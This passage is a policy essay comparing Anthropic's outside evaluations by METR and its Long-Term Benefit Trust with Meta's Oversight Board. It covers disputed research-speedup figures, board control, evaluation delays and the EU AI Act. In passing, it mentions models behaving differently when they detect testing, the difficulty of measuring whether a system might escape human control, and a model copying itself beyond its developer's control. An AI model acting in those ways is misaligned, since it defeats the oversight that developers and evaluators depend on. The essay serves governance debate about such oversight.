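METR may have agreed simply because the risk was low. An honest evaluator and a timid one would write much the same review of a safe model, so these reviews can't show how METR would act if it thought a model was dangerous. In November METR did contradict Anthropic on a more awkward question, whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though it again accepted that catastrophic risk was low.

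The dispute was partly about how Anthropic had described its own figures. In its public report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was technically true, much like Facebook's claim that cross-check involved a "small number of decisions", but this time an outsider with access could point out the problem.

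A fitting test for the Oversight Board is whether a company gives up something it wanted because an outsider objected. By that test, METR's published reviews prove little so far. Anthropic can also cite METR's agreement that the risk was low, as Meta cited the election studies, and many people will remember only the agreement.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another check, meant to keep the company to its mission. Like the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, it is a Delaware purpose trust. Meta's trust holds money to pay the Board's expenses, whereas Anthropic's holds a special class of shares that carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect directors, at first only one and later more.

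Yoshino and Lemos write that by July 2026 directors appointed by the trust held a majority of Anthropic's board. This gives the trust much more power over Anthropic than the Oversight Board or its trustees have ever had over Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. A majority of directors can replace a chief executive, delay a model or insist that METR stay. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors after consulting the company, whereas Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust.

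The power has limits that outsiders can't fully assess. Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement wasn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust in ways few people understand. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but determined investors could also use it to weaken the trust when it is most needed.

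Anthropic's shareholders may soon change as well. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that the company had filed the papers for a public share offering. A listing normally forces a company to disclose more about who can outvote whom, which would help with the first complaint, but it also brings in investors who care mainly about returns. The directors owe legal duties to the company. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets them weigh its mission against profit, but nobody yet knows how they would choose if a delay cost billions.

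Unlike the Oversight Board, Anthropic's trust doesn't publish reasoned decisions. It doesn't test models either, and a director could lose an argument over a dangerous release without the public ever hearing about it. METR has evidence and a right to publish it, but no authority over Anthropic. The directors have that authority, but no duty to explain their decisions publicly. Anthropic could require them to reply in writing to METR's findings, as Meta must reply to the Board.

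### Where the comparison breaks down

The Oversight Board can understand most cases from one post and its context. An AI evaluator has to judge how a system will behave across an enormous number of uses, most of which haven't happened yet. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as bad. If each incident occupied one transcript, a person who read 100,000 transcripts at random would have had this chance of finding any of them:

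4 × 100,000 / 481,000,000 ≈ 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200

These failures are therefore too rare to find by reading a sample, and evaluators need software to search for them. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. An evaluator who relies on the company's search tools still depends on the company, even with access to every record, so the right to bring outside tools is more important than it sounds. Transluce has obtained that right in part.

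A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, whereas a photograph stays the same when the Board reviews it. Evaluators also have no standard as settled as a published rule on nudity. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could check. Although the Board and Meta often disagreed about which rule applied to a post, they could both examine the post.

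Mistakes with AI models can also be harder to reverse than mistakes in content moderation. Meta can restore a post it wrongly deleted, though it may be too late to matter to the user. The difference is one of degree, since Meta can't undo violence that a post helped to cause. But a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, or copied itself beyond its developer's control, could do more damage than all but a few posts. The Board has months to decide a standard case, while AI evaluators need to get their findings to the people in charge before the company releases a model or, for some dangers, before it uses the model itself.

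Outside reviewers currently report long after the date their reviews cover. METR's November review concerned models from 15 July, nearly four months earlier. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice its former rate, that delay covers as much progress as about seven and a half months did before.

AI developers also face stronger law than Facebook did in 2018, at least in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR's staff began work at Anthropic ten days after those powers took effect. In Europe, an AI company therefore can't defend voluntary access by saying that nobody else could examine the company, as the Oversight Board's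 defenders reasonably could in 2018. Still, the DSA's slow start on data access suggests that a legal power may take a long time to produce any evidence.

### A stage before law, or a substitute for it

The best argument for voluntary access is that legislators don't yet know what to require. If Cotra is right that nobody has settled methods for auditing the worst risks, a law passed today might force companies to buy audits that measure very little. Evaluators inside the companies can find out which records matter, how many people the work takes, and which redactions make a conclusion impossible to check. Legislators can then write the answers into law.

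Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one leading company shows that a safety measure is practical and so raises the standard expected of the others. OpenAI's pledge gives this some support. Altman made it in response to Anthropic's pledge, and less than three months earlier OpenAI was still approving METR's text. Yoshino and Lemos likewise want both legislation and self-governance, because they expect laws to lag behind the technology.

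Social Science One is a platform precedent for learning from such trials, since Persily's proposal for compulsory data access grew out of it. Legislators could learn from that partnership because its participants said publicly that it was going wrong. AI evaluators can do the same only if their contracts let them, so the right to describe what a company withheld is one of the most valuable terms they have won. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

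Gyges argues against the proposal on the grounds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and objects to the comparison with banks. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges also thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Given later evidence, that goes too far, because an evasive company would probably not have let METR publish that it had redacted most of the key evidence. But Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the authority, so this is still, in Michael Wagner's phrase, "independence by permission."

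Companies can also scale back voluntary promises before anyone uses them. Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September, and nine weeks later OpenAI offered pilots with narrower terms. No regulator could object, because no law had required the pledge.

AI developers' critics have more evidence than Facebook's critics had when they warned that self-regulation would displace law. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to Mowshowitz, it was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. It also appeared to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei responded to criticism by accepting that the company could have handled the draft better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had backed SB 53,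 California's law on advanced AI, when supporting regulation was politically risky.

The draft shows that a company can welcome evaluators while trying to limit what governments may do. It doesn't show that any member of Congress thought METR's presence made a law unnecessary, and critics of the Oversight Board never showed that any member thought so about the Board.

The claim that voluntary access is only a first stage would be much easier to believe if Anthropic and OpenAI supported a law requiring every leading developer to grant the same access, with a regulator to settle disputes over redactions. Until such a law passes, they could agree by contract to give evaluators a year's notice before ending access. A company that regretted inviting METR in would then have to keep giving it access for at least one more round of reports.
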